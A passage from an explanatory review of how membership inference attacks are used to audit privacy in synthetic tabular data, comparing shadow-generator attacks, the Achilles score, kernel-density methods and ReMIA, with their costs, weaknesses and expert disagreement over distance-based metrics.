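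The attacks in *ReMIA* used 1,200 generators per record, 1,000 to train the attack and 200 to test it. Synthpop takes at most about six seconds to learn from 1,000 records and generate data, so the generation for one attack takes at most about two hours. PATE-GAN can take more than eight minutes per run, or almost a week per attack. Larger tables take much longer. Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, ran five neural generators on half of the UK census sample, about 285,000 people, and each took roughly six to ten hours. At six hours per run, an attack with 1,200 generators would take 300 days for a single person.

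The attacks also need a lot of real data. The requirements reported in *ReMIA* for training sets of 1,000 records were:

| Test | Generator runs | Extra real records, as a multiple of the training set | Other computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 1 | 1 | under 0.2 seconds |
| DOMIAS, the density-ratio attack | 1 | 6 | about 3 seconds |
| ReMIA | 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 8 to 23 seconds |
| Shadow-generator attack on one record | 1,200 | 20 to 74 | 16 seconds to over an hour |

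A hospital with 1,000 patients who have a rare disease is unlikely to have records of another 20,000. Less demanding methods try to target fewer people, use fewer generators, or both.

### Choosing whom to attack

Meeus and colleagues proposed a score, known as the Achilles score after their paper's title, to pick out the people most at risk. It is the average distance from a person's record to the five nearest other records in the real data:

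score(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅) / 5

The distances are based on the angle between records and range from 0 to 1. Computing them doesn't require a generator, so a data owner can rank everyone with little computation and use the available computing power for attacks on the people with the highest scores.

To test the score, they attacked ten records chosen by each of four methods. Two of the rival methods came from earlier attack research: picking people with a rare value in one column, and picking people whose combination of values would be least likely if the columns were independent. The average AUCs were:

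| How they chose the ten records | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, Baynet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, Baynet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Rare value | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Least likely combination | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Achilles score | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The Achilles score came first each time, though its lead of 0.02 in the last column is small compared with the variation between records. Changing the number of neighbours between 1 and 50 made little difference. With Synthpop, even the randomly chosen census respondents had an average AUC of 0.73, so a developer can't assume that people with low scores are safe.

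Like DCR, the score treats a unique value in a categorical column as it would any other mismatch. Suppose the patient from Iceland shares her nine other values with at least five patients. She differs from each of them in one column out of ten, so her score is 0.1. Another patient differs from his nearest neighbours in three columns, but hundreds of people share each of his values. His score is 0.3, so the auditor would attack him first. But against IndHist, the attack on her has an AUC of about 0.82, while his record is almost undetectable because IndHist only counts values. The auditor could fix this particular problem by adding everyone with a unique value to the list of targets.

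Deleting the records with the highest scores may not solve the problem either. Meeus and colleagues cite earlier research on other machine-learning models, which found that removing the most exposed records made some of the remaining ones more exposed.

### Curves fitted to distances

The method of Pathak and colleagues, published in March 2026, needs no extra generators. It has four steps:

1. Combine the training records with an equal number of records kept out of training.
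2. Measure the distance from each one to its nearest synthetic row.
3. Fit one smooth curve (a kernel density estimate) to the members' distances and another to the non-members'.
4. For a new record at distance d, divide the height of the members' curve by the sum of both heights. The result is the probability that the record is a member.

If the members' curve is at 6 for some distance and the non-members' curve is at 2, a record at that distance has a 75% chance of being a member. This method improves on the usual distance test by comparing the two groups across the whole range of distances. It also gives each record a probability, which lets the auditor examine the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

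The auditor's version, which knows who was in the training data, had these accuracies on four datasets, where guessing scores 50%:

| Dataset | CTGAN | TVAE | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-IV) | 76% | 89% | 68% |
| Hospital discharges in Texas | 84% | 78% | 98% |
| UK census | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| COVID-19 survey | 51% | 54% | 58% |

The hospital figures are surprisingly high for attacks on ordinary patients in such large datasets. They may reflect memorization, but any other difference between the two halves of the real data would also produce them. Running the same test on a generator trained on neither half would distinguish between the two explanations.

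There is little evidence that this method tracks stronger attacks. Pathak and colleagues say it is about 200,000 times faster than shadow-generator attacks "while preserving attack accuracy", but they compared the two methods only on running time. The speed figure assumes a separate shadow-generator attack on each of tens or hundreds of thousands of records.

They did compare their outsider's version, which has to guess who the members are, with a simple distance threshold. The outsider's version had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On the MIMIC-IV data, though, its scores only approached 0.67 as the threshold rose, and anyone can get 0.67 by calling every record a member.

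They also report that the auditor's version found at least 10% of members in TVAE's census data at a false-positive rate of one in a million. This is hard to reconcile with their other results, in which members' and non-members' distances were statistically indistinguishable and took only 7 to 14 different values. A cut-off that flags a tenth of the members should then also flag about a tenth of the non-members. The test also had only about 85,000 non-members, too few to measure a false-positive rate that low.

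The method uses only the distance to the nearest synthetic row, so it has the same weakness as DCR. The respondent from the Netherlands would get the same probability whether or not "Holland-Netherlands" appeared in the release, unless its appearance changed that distance. The method also uses the same two curves for everyone. In the Texas data, the probability of membership fell steadily as distance grew, so an unusual patient far from all synthetic rows would look like a non-member whether or not they had been in the training data.

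### Two generators instead of 1,200

ReMIA, which the vendor Aindo introduced in May 2026, replaces the usual question of whether a person was in the training data. It tests whether an attacker can tell which of two training sets the person was in. For a hospital with 1,500 patients, it could work like this:

1. Split the patients at random into groups A, B and C of 500 each.
2. Train one generator on A and C, and a second generator of the same type on B and C.
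3. Draw a synthetic dataset from each.
4. Train a neural network to tell the two synthetic datasets apart, and continue until it has almost memorized which row came from which (an AUC of 0.99).
5. Give the network the real patients in A and B, and calculate its AUC for telling the two groups apart.

An AUC near 0.5 means the network detected no sign of which patients each generator was trained on. Because the groups are random, an AUC well above 0.5 shows that the synthetic data depend on the particular patients used for training.

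ReMIA found leakage in 24 of 33 combinations of dataset and generator, compared with 22 for DOMIAS and three for DCR. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with those of shadow-generator attacks on a typical record, but only 0.17 with attacks on the most unusual record. The results for the Californian housing data show the difference:

| Generator | ReMIA, AUC | Attack on a typical record, AUC | Attack on the most unusual record, AUC |
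|---|---|---|---|
| Baynet | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Synthpop | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Aindo's generator | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| CTGAN | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.87 |

The low correlation is partly due to the housing record. The attack detected it with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.88 for six of the seven generators tested, including one with differential privacy at ε = 10, so its results barely differ among those six. Still, a developer who relied on ReMIA would conclude that CTGAN was nearly harmless on these data and miss a record that an attacker could detect most of the time.

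ReMIA avoids the distance problem because its network can learn from a single revealing value. If "Holland-Netherlands" appeared in only one of the two synthetic datasets, the network could use it to place the Dutch respondent. But ReMIA reports one average for everyone. If the network correctly placed one person from a group of 500 and guessed about the rest, the AUC would rise by 0.001. Calculating ReMIA's score separately for people with high Achilles scores might help, and Aindo's researchers suggest testing outliers in future work.

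ReMIA also tests generators trained on part of the data, not the file the hospital will publish. If the program that prepares the final release accidentally includes real rows, ReMIA won't detect them, but a count of exact matches will.

### Where experts disagree

*A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a panel of 13 privacy specialists rated proposed recommendations anonymously over three rounds in 2024. The panel agreed, with a median rating of 4 out of 5, that nobody should use stand-alone similarity measures to report privacy. Distance is still acceptable as part of a membership or attribute attack.

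The paper gives three reasons. A synthetic row may resemble a real record that identifies nobody, or it may be the closest row to several people at once. It may also match someone's age and postcode but have the wrong diagnosis, so a person who "recognized" them would learn something false. These reasons mostly concern false alarms. A separate objection is that synthetic data can leak information about someone without containing a similar row, as it did for the Dutch respondent. This is arguably more serious for a developer deciding whether to publish.

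The panel also recommended testing all records, not only a preselected "vulnerable" group (median rating 5), which conflicts with using the Achilles score to save computing time. Pilgram and colleagues argue that someone with rare characteristics may be easy to identify but hard to learn anything new about, so a preselected group may not contain the people most at risk. The results in *ReMIA* support them in one respect, because across generators, the results of attacks on the most unusual record had no correlation with those of attacks on a typical one. But nobody can run shadow-generator attacks on every patient in a large hospital, so in practice the recommendation favours attacks that need less computing but may miss more.

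Khaled El Emam, the paper's senior author, sat on the panel and owns shares in a company that bought his synthetic data business. The panel also endorsed a baseline he had proposed for membership tests.

Guitart (2026), in *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients*, takes a more favourable view of distance measures. He proposes what evidence drug companies should submit to regulators when they use synthetic patients in clinical trials. For privacy, he recommends DCR and nearest neighbour distance ratios to detect memorization, together with membership and attribute attacks.

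Both proposals require attacks, but they differ on whether a good distance result should count as evidence of privacy. If a release must pass every test, adding DCR can only make the requirements stricter, but if assessors combine the results, a good distance score can hide a bad attack result. Nanevski and colleagues, for example, summarize privacy with the median of 19 measures, several of them distances. That median would be reassuring even if nine of the measures showed serious leakage, as long as the other ten were reassuring.

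Their membership measure is also a substitute for the attack that matters most, an attack on the generator itself. They considered such attacks too demanding, so they attacked classifiers trained on the real data, using the synthetic data to prepare the attack. Such a classifier can reveal which patients it was trained on even if the synthetic data contain no information about them.

Nobody has established what score is good enough. Guitart cites a 9% limit on disclosure risk from Canadian and European regulators, but acknowledges that the regulators designed it for publishing clinical data and that nobody has calibrated it for synthetic patients. The panel considered a threshold for membership tests but remained uncertain. Nanevski and colleagues, who worked with data protection officers and lawyers, concluded that a fixed threshold on any one measure cannot determine whether a release complies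 with the law.
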